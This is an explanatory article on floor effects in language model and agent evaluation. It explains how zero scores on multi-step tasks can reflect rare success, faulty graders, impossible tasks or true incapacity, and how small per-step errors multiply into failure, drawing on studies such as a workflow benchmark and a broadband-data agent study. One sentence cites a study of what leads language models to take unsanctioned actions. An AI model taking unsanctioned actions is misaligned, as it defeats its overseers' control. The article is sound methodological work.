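# Zero Scores on Multi-Step Tasks: Floor Effects in Language Model Evaluation and How to Tell Incapacity from Measurement Problems

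## What a floor effect is and what a score of zero can mean

A floor effect occurs when many scores fall at the lowest value a test can give. The term comes from psychology and education, where it usually means that a test is too hard for the people who take it. Most intelligence tests, for example, report no IQ below 40. If an examiner gives an adult test to preschool children, many will score at or near that limit, even though some are well ahead of others. The examiner needs an easier test to see those differences.

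A floor can hide how far below average someone is. In *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014) describe a 10-year-old with a raw score of 10 on one subtest. Children of that age average 24.31, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3.37, so this child is 4.25 standard deviations below the average. The official scale stops at three standard deviations below, where it gives the lowest possible score, 1. Without the floor, the child would have scored −2.75. In an earlier sample of children with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, 94% of the boys scored at the floor in arithmetic. When researchers rescored that sample without a floor, the new scores matched the children's everyday skills more closely than the official ones did, which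 suggests that the differences hidden by the floor were real.

The share of lowest scores that counts as a floor effect is a matter of convention. *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, a study of preschool children, notes that there is no universally accepted definition. Some health researchers set the threshold at more than 15% of respondents, as *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* does. Measured variance shrinks as the share at the floor grows. If a fifth of a normally distributed group scores at the floor, the measured variance is about 69% of the true variance. If everyone does, the measured variance is zero, and the scores can't show any difference between groups or treatments.

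Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also show floor effects when researchers give them multi-step tasks. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) compared six ways of presenting small models with their own failed actions. He included easy tasks because without them the smallest models score zero with all six methods, which leaves nothing to compare. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) found that a very small model completed none of their 256 tasks. They warn that this does not show that the task features they varied have no effect.

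Nobody takes an IQ of 40, the lowest score on the test, to mean the absence of intelligence, so readers know that it stands for a range of values. A success rate of zero can also stand for a range, but it can instead be the model's true success rate.

### How a multi-step evaluation runs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can handle purchasing. The model must find the cheapest of three suppliers for a replacement pump, enter the order in a database and report the total price. An evaluator prepares the starting state (three price lists and an empty order table) and decides what counts as success. The model then receives a prompt containing the instructions, the tools it may use and the required format for requesting them.

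A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the scaffold, lets it act as an agent. When the model writes a tool call, such as a request to open a price list, the scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or length. A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader should normally check the final state of the environment. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

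A run is one attempt by a model at one task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). A condition is one setting of whatever a study varies, such as the short prompt in a study that compares short and long prompts. The protocol is everything the evaluation fixes apart from the model, including the prompt, tools, limits, number of runs and scoring. Many evaluations of this kind score only end-to-end success, so an agent gets credit only for completing the whole task. An agent that orders the right pump but misreports the price gets the same zero as one that never opens a price list.

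Since a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often repeat a task and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses this formula to separate what a model usually gets right from what it can get right at all. If p is 2%, pass@10 is about 18% and pass@100 is about 87%. If p is exactly zero, pass@k is zero for every k. However, runs may not be independent. Anthropic mentions runs that all fail because the test machine has too little memory, and an evaluator learns little more from a hundred such runs than from one.

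### Four explanations, one score sheet

Now let four teams try the pump task, each with its own model and its own copy of the test, for ten runs each.

| Explanation | What happened in the ten runs | Recorded successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success too rare to be seen | The model completes the task in about 3 runs out of 100, and none of these ten was among them | 0 of 10 |
| Protocol that loses or misjudges good work | The model placed the right order seven times and reported "1,240.00"; the grader accepts only "1240" | 0 of 10 |
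| Impossible task | The agent's account can read the database but cannot write to it, so nobody could place the order | 0 of 10 |
| Intrinsic incapacity | The model mixed up the suppliers' prices every time, and kept doing so after the team had checked the test, improved the prompt and allowed more steps | 0 of 10 |

The teams' score sheets are identical, so any statistics they compute from them will be the same, but they need different remedies: more runs, a repaired grader, a new database account or a better model.

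A model can score zero on a task it sometimes solves. If it succeeds in 3% of runs, it has a 74% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.97 to the tenth power), so zero is the most likely score from ten runs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference between lost ability and unreliable performance with a hypothetical model and ten tasks. The model might lose the ability to do four tasks and solve the other six every time, or it might still solve nine tasks some of the time but no task every time. Its pass rate drops in both cases, but only in the first has it lost the ability to do most of the tasks it fails.

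Some protocols used in practice also fail to credit good work. Gumaan had to discard a full set of runs because his prompt contained a sample dialogue with speaker labels. The models copied a label into their replies, and the parsing code rejected them. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), a study of how well models replace words in a text according to rules, describes a flaw in the researchers' earlier scoring. That scoring compared the answer and reference line by line, so once a model lost its place, every later item counted as wrong. A zero could mean either a wrong word or an answer that the method could not check.

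Such a floor can also exaggerate differences. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) examined agents under a range of scaffolds and found that 16 of 512 average scores were below 2 out of 100. The three benchmarks with the most near-zero scores also had the largest differences between scaffolds, at 44 to 48 points. On one of them, the question-answering test SQuAD, all the labelled failures involved the required answer format. A scaffold that only corrected the format would therefore appear to produce a large gain in ability on that test.

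According to Anthropic, when a frontier model has zero successes in a hundred runs, the cause is most often a broken task. This is a practitioners' rule of thumb that covers only the most capable models, so it gives no reason to suspect the tasks when a very small model fails, as in the study by Anand and his co-authors. The line between an impossible task and a faulty grader is also not always clear. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks in one particular place. An agent passes if it happens to guess that place.

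Intrinsic incapacity is failure that remains when the protocol is sound and the evaluators have made a documented effort to get the model's best performance. No single run can show it directly. Evaluators infer it by ruling out other explanations for the zero, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how thoroughly they have done this.

The zeros in a real evaluation often have different causes. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of 18 systems on loosely specified business requests, 548 of 2,646 runs scored zero. Of these, 509 were invalid under the benchmark's rules and 39 were valid but earned nothing for quality. The surviving records contain no specific reason for 61 of the zeros. The zeros were also concentrated in particular cases more than in particular systems. On one case, 17 of the 18 systems scored zero in all three repeats. Either a defective case or a very hard one would produce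 that pattern.

### Ability and its display in a test

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, its display on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies this distinction to machines, defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without the knowledge, and a well-prepared student may fail out of nerves. A student who cannot solve a problem in their head may solve it at once with pen and paper.

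Evaluators observe only performance. Hu and Frank (2024) stress in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that failures are especially hard to interpret, because a test also makes demands unrelated to the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model can track another person's false belief. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

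Saying that a model "cannot" do a task is incomplete, because philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A good swimmer stranded in a desert has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability to swim there. A zero under one protocol is evidence about the specific ability. Drawing a conclusion about the general ability requires deciding which conditions are fair. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under a set of appropriate conditions. The evaluator must still decide which conditions are appropriate.

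The philosopher David Lewis held that someone is able to do a thing if and only if there is no obstacle to it, and he counted as an obstacle only what would still prevent it if things were slightly different. If one extra line in the prompt would explain the answer format, the format is hardly an obstacle in this sense. A model that needs weeks of further training arguably does face an obstacle, since that is more than a slight difference, and there are many cases in between. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model can go from failing a task to succeeding at it when it is allowed to write out a longer chain of reasoning first. So a claim of incapacity should state the conditions of the test and how much help the model had.

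A claim that a model cannot do a task should also state what success rate would count as being able to do it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a success rate below about 2.3% as negligible, based on zero successes in 128 runs. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* counts a question as within a model's reach if its success rate is above a threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. A task that a model completes once in 200 runs is therefore out of reach by the first standard but may be within reach by the second.

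### Mistakes in both directions

The seriousness of wrongly concluding that a system cannot do a task depends on the purpose of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists purposes that include assuring safety and predicting whether future models could cause catastrophic harm. In such a setting, a faulty grader could make a dangerous system look harmless. The errors can be large. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after bug fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, but these scores do not show how much each change contributed.

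The opposite mistake is to blame the test for a model's real limit. This mistake is easy to make when the test also has a flaw, as in Gumaan's experiments. His half-billion-parameter model solved 42% of 24 tasks, and 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. He traced the repetition to the scaffold, which showed the model its failed calls word for word. When he blocked the repeats, their share fell to 8%, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where the scaffold needed a tool call, and Gumaan argues that rearranging the record of past calls cannot fix this.

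Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers almost always use the distinction between competence and performance to question models' successes, and rarely to question their failures. The complaint seems fair, but a model's defender can always imagine a hidden ability behind a zero, so applying the distinction to failures takes some discipline. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a workable rule: a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. Anyone who blames the test must then supply such an explanation and let others check it. In the pump example, the team can check in a few minutes by rescoring its ten reports with a grader that accepts both ways of writing the price. If the zeros remain, the grader didn't cause them.

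## Two studies with zero in every condition

In two recent studies, every run failed under the conditions the researchers most wanted to compare. One team concluded that it could learn nothing about those conditions from its experiment. The other concluded that AI agents face fundamental barriers, though its own records give reasons to doubt this.

### An eight-operation workflow

Anand and colleagues wanted to know which structural features of a task make agents fail. They built an artificial workflow of eight operations, some of which can only be carried out after others. The workflow uses numbered registers that each hold a value from 0 to 7. To carry out an operation, the model names it and picks a slot from a shuffled list of codes. The pick is right if the slot's code matches the current value of the register the operation depends on. The operation then adds a fixed amount to one register,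 and values above 7 wrap round to 0.

Suppose an operation depends on register 3, which holds 5, and the operation's list of codes is 2, 7, 0, 5, 1, 6, 3, 4. The model must pick the fourth slot, which contains the matching code, 5. The operation then adds 4 to register 6, which changes its value from 7 to 3. If a later operation depends on register 6, the model must pick code 3, but a model that missed the update will pick 7. If a list has only two codes, the correct code is 0 for an even register value and 1 for an odd one.

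The model fails and the run ends at its first invalid action, such as starting an operation too early, picking the wrong slot or writing something the software can't read.

The team varied five features, each with two settings:

- the arrangement of the operations: separate chains, or layers in which each operation waits for the whole layer before it
- the length of the longest chain of prerequisites: 2 or 8
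- the number of codes in each list: 2 or 8
- the number of registers in use: 1 or 8
- the feedback after each operation: only the latest change, or the current value of every register.

Either kind of feedback is enough to work out every value, but a model that sees only the changes has to keep track of the values itself.

The combinations make 2^5 = 32 conditions. The team used the same eight random seeds (numbers that fix details such as the starting values) in each condition, which gave 256 tasks. About 64 of these appear to be duplicates, because when the longest chain has eight operations, all the operations are in that chain and the two arrangements are identical.

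The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, quantized (compressed by storing each parameter less precisely). The team ran it at temperature zero, so it always picked the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and repeating a task would normally give the same answer. The model could write at most 64 tokens per decision, which is enough for an action in JSON, a standard format for structured data, but leaves little room for reasoning.

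It completed none of the 256 tasks and only 21 of the 2,048 operations. The format was rarely the problem, since 255 of its 277 decisions (92.1%) were valid JSON with the required fields. These errors ended the runs:

| Error that ended the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started an operation before its prerequisites were complete | 162 |
| Picked the wrong slot | 54 |
| Other invalid action | 18 |
| JSON without the required structure | 16 |
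| Invalid JSON | 6 |

Random guessing would have done about as well. Half the tasks start with four of the eight operations available and the other half with only one, so a randomly chosen operation is available 5 times in 16 on average. A random slot is right half the time in a list of two and an eighth of the time in a list of eight, which also averages 5 in 16. A guesser would therefore get the first operation right in 25 of the 256 tasks, while the model completed 21 operations in total. These results show no sign that the model used the rules. It may have been unable to follow them or may have needed more room to reason, and the scores don't show which.

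The tasks were possible. A short program that keeps track of every register and checks the codes until it finds the right one solved all 49,152 tasks in the team's main study. This program is a positive control, a solver known to be correct, but it doesn't read a prompt or write JSON, so its success doesn't rule out a fault in the text interface.

Results from a second language model partly fill that gap. The team gave GPT-6 Luna, a far more capable model, 16 tasks of the same family through a similar text interface. It completed 8 of the 16 workflows and 88 of the 128 operations. Even one completed workflow would show that a language model can complete such a workflow through text alone.

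Sixteen runs are too few to show much else. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The comparisons between settings are even weaker, because each setting had only eight runs. GPT-6 Luna completed six of the eight tasks with long lists of codes and two of the eight with short lists. Taken literally, this means that adding wrong answers made the task easier. If list length made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 13% of the time, and the team made four such comparisons.

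To save runs, the team tested only 8 of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that the settings of any three features determine the setting of the fourth. An apparent effect of list length could therefore be a joint effect of the other three features. The team also used only two seeds. In an earlier pilot with three runs per setting, GPT-6 Luna did slightly better with long chains of prerequisites than with short ones, but in the 16 runs it did worse with long chains. Anand and colleagues rightly treat all these differences as descriptions of a few runs.

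The small model's results look much more precise, but this is misleading. To estimate the effect of a feature, the team subtracted the success rate at one setting from the rate at the other. Each setting had 128 tasks and no successes, so all five differences were 0.0 percentage points. The team then calculated intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws eight seeds at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. After many draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Since every seed had only failures, every draw gave a difference of zero, and each interval ran from 0.0 to 0.0.

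These intervals don't prove that none of the five features matters, even though they appear perfectly precise. A bootstrap can only reuse outcomes that occurred, so it can't allow for a success that the experiment happened not to produce. In the same paper, a program that chose operations in random order had no successes in 256 runs, although its true success rate was 1 in 70.

Anand and colleagues call the experiment a failed calibration because the tasks were too hard for this model on this interface. Features such as longer chains or missing register values may well make such a model fail more often, but the experiment could not detect this because the model already failed every time. Every task it faced required eight operations. The team also had a four-operation version, on which the model might sometimes have succeeded, but they tested only simple programs on it, not the language model.

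### Six agents and a broadband database

Lovin and Wallsten (2025), in *From Simple to Impossible*, tested agents on a chore familiar to social scientists: downloading public data and doing a simple calculation. Their study, for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, used the national broadband map of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. They wrote four prompts:

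- **Latest file, exact instructions:** go to the site, click "Download" and get the most recent fibre data for Iowa.
- **Latest file, looser instructions:** get the same data, with no mention of the button.
- **All data:** download "all the fiber data for Iowa".
- **Analysis:** download the data and find how many locations in Iowa gained fibre each year between December 2022 and December 2024.

The study tested one agent from OpenAI, one from Google and four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude, running each agent 25 times per prompt. Anthropic withdrew the oldest Claude before the analysis runs. The agents saw only screenshots and acted by controlling the screen. A run ended after 50 steps or when the agent stopped acting.

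The agents downloaded the latest file in an average of 52% of runs with exact instructions and 46% with looser ones. No agent ever succeeded on the all-data or analysis prompts. Lovin and Wallsten conclude that "fundamental capability barriers" remain and that more specific instructions make little difference.

Their detailed results are more complicated. They counted a run as a complete success only if the agent did exactly what they had asked, so downloading the right file twice did not qualify. For the analysis prompt, they also recorded whether the agent obtained the data for all three years, 2022 to 2024. The table compares the two ways of counting.

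| Agent | Latest file, exact instructions: complete success | Same prompt: right file obtained | Analysis: complete success | Same prompt: all three years obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4% | 12% | not run | not run |
| Claude 3.7 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude 4 | 76% | 76% | 0% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 | 72% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini | 76% | 100% | 0% | 28% |

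The last column conflicts with the study's summary, which gives a success rate of 0% for downloading multiple files. On the analysis prompt, the agents obtained all three years of data in about 55% of runs on average, and Claude 4.5 did so every time. The zero comes from the all-data prompt, where the agents usually downloaded only the latest release. To reach earlier releases, they had to open a menu labelled "Availability Data As Of". Only Gemini opened it, and it didn't finish the task.

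The agents most likely read "all the fiber data" as all the data available for the current release. Two versions of Claude also downloaded summary files, which fits that reading. The analysis prompt named the dates, and agents given that prompt often found the older files. Lovin and Wallsten acknowledge that the all-data prompt could perhaps have been clearer, but they did not test a clearer version.

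This also weakens their finding about instructions. Their regression, a statistical model that estimates the effects of several features at once, could analyze complete success only for the two latest-file prompts, because the other two had no successes. On those two prompts, looser wording lowered success by 8.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the margin of error includes a drop of about 20 points, and the only wording difference that mattered was whether the prompt mentioned the download button. The comparison therefore can't show whether clearer instructions would help an agent collect several years of data.

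A second regression covered all four prompts and counted partial progress. It estimated that needing data from several years reduced progress by 24 points. With only four prompts, that estimate rests mainly on comparing a request for "the most recent" data with a request for "all the" data, so it can't separate the difficulty of fetching several files from a misunderstanding of the word "all". Lovin and Wallsten also report that looser wording did no extra harm on complex tasks, but four prompts are too few to test this unless the regression leaves out one of the other features.

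The zero on the analysis prompt is better evidence of a limit, but the tools may have caused part of it. Gemini's tool supported only web browsing, so that agent couldn't have done the calculation. Agents that opened the data used a spreadsheet program, where the large files caused trouble. None tried to write a script, as a researcher probably would with files this large. Lovin and Wallsten suggest that later work test agents that use a command line, where they could request data from the FCC directly.

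The analysis task also lacked a positive control. The researchers showed that a person could do the all-data download by completing it themselves in 55 seconds, whereas the agents failed after about 7 minutes. The researchers report no human time for the analysis, and nobody showed that it could be finished from screenshots within 50 steps.

The scaffold may also have contributed. To save space, it shortened the record of what an agent had already done. For Claude and Gemini, a separate copy of the model summarised this record every five responses. Claude 3.7 and 4.5 kept downloading files they already had, apparently because they had lost track of earlier downloads. The summaries may have left out this information, or the models may have failed to use it. Runs with the full record would help show which happened.

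The number of runs is a smaller weakness. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail 25 times in a row about 28% of the time, so zero successes from one agent don't rule out occasional success. But if all six agents had that success rate, the chance that all 150 runs on the all-data prompt would fail is less than one in a thousand, so success under this protocol was clearly rare.

The results therefore support the conclusion that agents working from screenshots did not finish the analysis within 50 steps and did not take "all the fiber data" to include earlier releases. This is a narrower conclusion than "fundamental capability barriers".

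Later experience also suggests that the barriers were not lasting. *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, October 2026) describes a study of broadband subsidies that took Wallsten about two weeks. Claude, running as an agent, assembled data from the FCC and other sources, wrote and ran the code, and estimated the regressions. Wallsten chose the questions and comparison groups and reviewed the results at each step. When OpenAI's Codex wrote its own code to re-estimate the regressions, 561 of the 563 numbers in the tables matched, and the other two were rounding errors. Because the tools, supervision and models all differed from those of 2025, it is unclear which change made the difference. A better model may have been essential, or the 2025 agents may already have been able to do much more with a command line.

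### How a floor distorts comparisons

A floor can make two very different models look alike. In the broadband study, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 each had a complete success rate of 4% on the latest-file prompt with exact instructions, and the regression on the two latest-file prompts found no significant difference between them. But with exact instructions, Claude 3.5 obtained the right file in only 12% of runs, while Claude 3.7 obtained it in every run. Claude 3.7 still scored near the floor because it kept downloading the file again, which the strict score counted as failure.

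More data does not solve this problem if the scores stay at the floor. *Robustness of statistical methods*, a 2019 simulation study, compared two groups that really differed while pushing more and more scores to the lowest value. The measured difference shrank towards zero, its confidence interval narrowed, and equivalence tests began to favour the conclusion that the groups were the same. The 0-of-256 experiment is the extreme case, with a difference of exactly zero and an interval of no width.

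A floor can also make a change look useful only for strong models. Suppose the company with the pump task gives two models a checklist of everything they need to do. The checklist raises the weak model's success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% and the strong model's from 20% to 50%. In percentage points, the strong model's gain is a hundred times as large.

The checklist does, however, multiply both models' odds of success by 4. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25 and a rate of 50% means odds of 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 4 always adds 1.39 to the log-odds.

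| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the checklist | 0.1% | 20% |
| Success with the checklist | 0.4% | 50% |
| Gain in percentage points | 0.3 | 30 |
| Log-odds without the checklist | −6.91 | −1.39 |
| Log-odds with the checklist | −5.52 | 0 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here, the checklist and the choice of model interact strongly in percentage points but not at all in log-odds. Psychologists know this problem well. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, which studies why people tend to believe statements they have seen before, notes that changing the scale can remove some interactions.

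The right scale depends on the question. A manager deciding whether to give the checklist to the weak model should look at percentage points, because three more successes per thousand runs are worth very little. A researcher who wants to know whether the checklist works the same way for both models has reason to prefer odds. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, argues for odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. On the odds scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%.

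However, log-odds don't solve the problem if the weak model never succeeds in the experiment. With 100 runs per condition, it has about a 61% chance of zero successes both with and without the checklist. Its log-odds then can't be calculated, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to each result. The weak model's two results are still identical, so its gain is 0, while a strong model that goes from 20 to 50 successes gains 1.37. The researcher would find an interaction on the log-odds scale too, although the true gains are equal.

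Floors can also create interactions between task features. In their main study, Anand and colleagues tested a program that could remember only two registers and check only four codes before guessing. With two codes in each list, going from one register to eight lowered its success rate by roughly 50 percentage points. With eight codes, it succeeded only about 2% of the time even with one register, so adding registers could hardly lower its score. The resulting interaction is about 48 points. It arises because the long lists had already made the program fail, but a careless reader might conclude that longer lists protect the program from its poor memory.

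Some interactions are real. If a checklist helps one model and harms another, no change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order will remove that pattern. Researchers can also test whether an interaction survives without the extreme scores. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which examines how models' abilities carry over between languages, did this for a ceiling effect. It found that the advantage of languages with plentiful training data was smaller in larger models. Large models may simply have had little room left to improve in those languages, and accuracy was above 90% for a quarter of all model and language pairs. When the researchers kept only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, the interaction remained, though they attribute about a quarter to a third of the original estimate to the ceiling. The same check at a floor would mean dropping the conditions in which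 a model almost never succeeds, which would leave no data in the 0-of-256 experiment.

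## How small errors per step multiply into failure

Anand and colleagues tried two language models on their eight-operation workflow. The stronger one, GPT-6 Luna, got 88 of its 96 attempted operations right (91.7%) but finished only 8 of its 16 workflows. These results are consistent, because a model with a 91.7% chance of getting each operation right would get all eight right about 50% of the time.

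### From step accuracy to end-to-end success

Take a task with n steps that fails at the first mistake. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gets the first step right, p₂ the probability that it gets the second step right after a correct first step, and so on. The probability of completing the task is the product of these step accuracies:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This is exact even if the steps influence each other, because each factor applies only to runs in which all earlier steps went right. If every step accuracy has the same value p, the product becomes

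P(success) = pⁿ

A model with a step accuracy of 90% completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. To succeed half the time on a 100-step task, a model needs a step accuracy of 0.5^(1/100), or about 99.3%.

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
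| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

When errors are rare, the success rate depends mainly on the expected number of errors per run. If e is the error rate per step, the success rate over n steps, pⁿ, is close to exp(−ne), where ne is the expected number of errors. A model with one expected error per run succeeds about 37% of the time, and a model with five succeeds about 0.7% of the time.

A modest gain in accuracy per step can therefore raise a model's score above zero. Suppose a team improves a model's step accuracy from 90% to 95% and runs each version 100 times on a 50-step task. The old version has a 60% chance of never succeeding, while the new one should succeed about eight times. The team might think the new version has gained an ability that the old one lacked, although it only makes half as many errors per step.

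Such a gain would be far too small to change other zero scores. The small model in the same workflow study completed 21 operations in 277 decisions, about 8%. If all operations were equally hard, it would finish an eight-operation workflow about once in a billion runs, and even a two-operation workflow about once in 170.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the length of task a model can handle. A model with step accuracy p falls to a success rate of s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99%, 138 steps at 99.5% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, although the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps.

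### Steps that are not alike

The formula pⁿ can be badly wrong when some steps are much harder than others. Suppose a 50-step task has 49 easy steps, each with 99.9% accuracy, and one hard step with 1% accuracy. The average step accuracy is 97.9%, so the formula gives a success rate of 35%, but the true rate is just under 1%. Improving the easy steps would barely change the true rate, while raising the hard step to 50% would bring it to 48%. The broadband agents had a similar problem with the all-data prompt, where almost everything depended on opening one menu.

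Average per-step accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model gets 99% of the steps right on half the tasks in a test and 81% on the other half. Its average is 90%, which would give a 0.5% success rate on 50-step tasks. In fact the model completes about 61% of the first half and almost none of the second, so its overall success rate is about 30%.

A weak ability can limit a whole task much as a hard step can. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,400 prompts. Half the prompts required one ability, such as reasoning, coding or image recognition, and the other half combined two. A grader model rated each answer from 1 to 5. In 58 cases, a model was clearly better at one ability of a pair than at the other. Its score on the combined prompts was below both single-ability scores in 38 of these cases, and between them but closer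 to the weaker one in the other 20.

They also tried improving one ability at a time by adding instructions to the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku was weaker at images than at reasoning. Instructions about images raised its image score by 3.7 points and its combined score by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points but lowered its image score by 1.0 and its combined score by 3.5. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also weaker at images, and instructions about images raised its image score by 6.2 points but did not improve its combined score. Its reasoning score had dropped by 3.3 points, making reasoning the weaker ability.

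These scores are quality ratings of single answers from 2024 models, so they don't test the product formula directly. The combined prompts may also have been harder in themselves. Combined scores clustered slightly below the weaker ability's score when GPT-4o did the grading, and slightly above it when a Claude model did. With both graders, though, a strong ability did little to make up for a weak one.

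### Recovery from errors

The product formula assumes that a single error fails the task, but agents can often repair their errors. If a model gets a step right with probability p and repairs an error with probability r, the step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r, which replaces p in the formula.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, give an idea of how large r can be. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help. In one case, an agent typed the airport code "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the problem one step later, and soon reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

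If an agent gets 90% of steps right and recovers from 52% of its errors, about 95% of steps are either correct or repaired, and the chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to about 8%. This estimate is rough because some errors are much easier to repair than others and repairs use up steps. Agents recovered from 55% of errors in one collection of mostly desktop tasks, but from 33% in a separate collection of web tasks. The web records had no screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some recoveries.

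Agents recover from mistakes more easily when something alerts them to the error. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, found that most agents eventually got past explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. Without an error message, they tended to forget details they had read earlier and skip late steps. Ten of the tested set-ups completed a three-step farming routine, but none cooked more than one basic kind of meal.

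An error message doesn't always help either. On at least 90% of test items, Gumaan's small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. He attributes 83% of this effect to the call's exact wording in the record. For such a model, r may be close to zero after a failed call.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

A model may fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it made mistakes carrying out a good one. To study only the second problem, Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed.

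In the main experiment, the models had from 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half its runs by turn 15. Under the equal-step formula, this implies a step accuracy of roughly 95%, well below its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

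Accuracy may have fallen as the runs went on because longer text is harder to work with, or because the models' earlier errors led to new ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

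Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and more errors are a likely continuation of a text full of errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history was correct, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

Self-conditioning does not change how often a model completes a task without error, because a run with one error has already failed by that standard. It matters when the model could still recover, or when the grader gives credit for later steps. It also makes step accuracy harder to measure. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their average therefore includes runs that had already gone wrong, in which models do worse. Using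 this average in the product formula would underestimate the chance of success.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not become less accurate when their history contained errors, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked without the reasoning from earlier turns and did not refer back to their old answers. Telling models to check their previous work was less effective. It helped some of them at first, but the checking filled up the context window, and models made new mistakes while checking.

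In a separate test, models had to add up a long list of numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the equal-step formula, these results imply step accuracies of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference that a test of single additions would hardly detect.

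Sinha and colleagues conclude that people should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle also involves this distinction. Their experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it has the right plan and the necessary knowledge, but not how often this happens in practice, where agents must usually make their own plans and choose among many possible actions.

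### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

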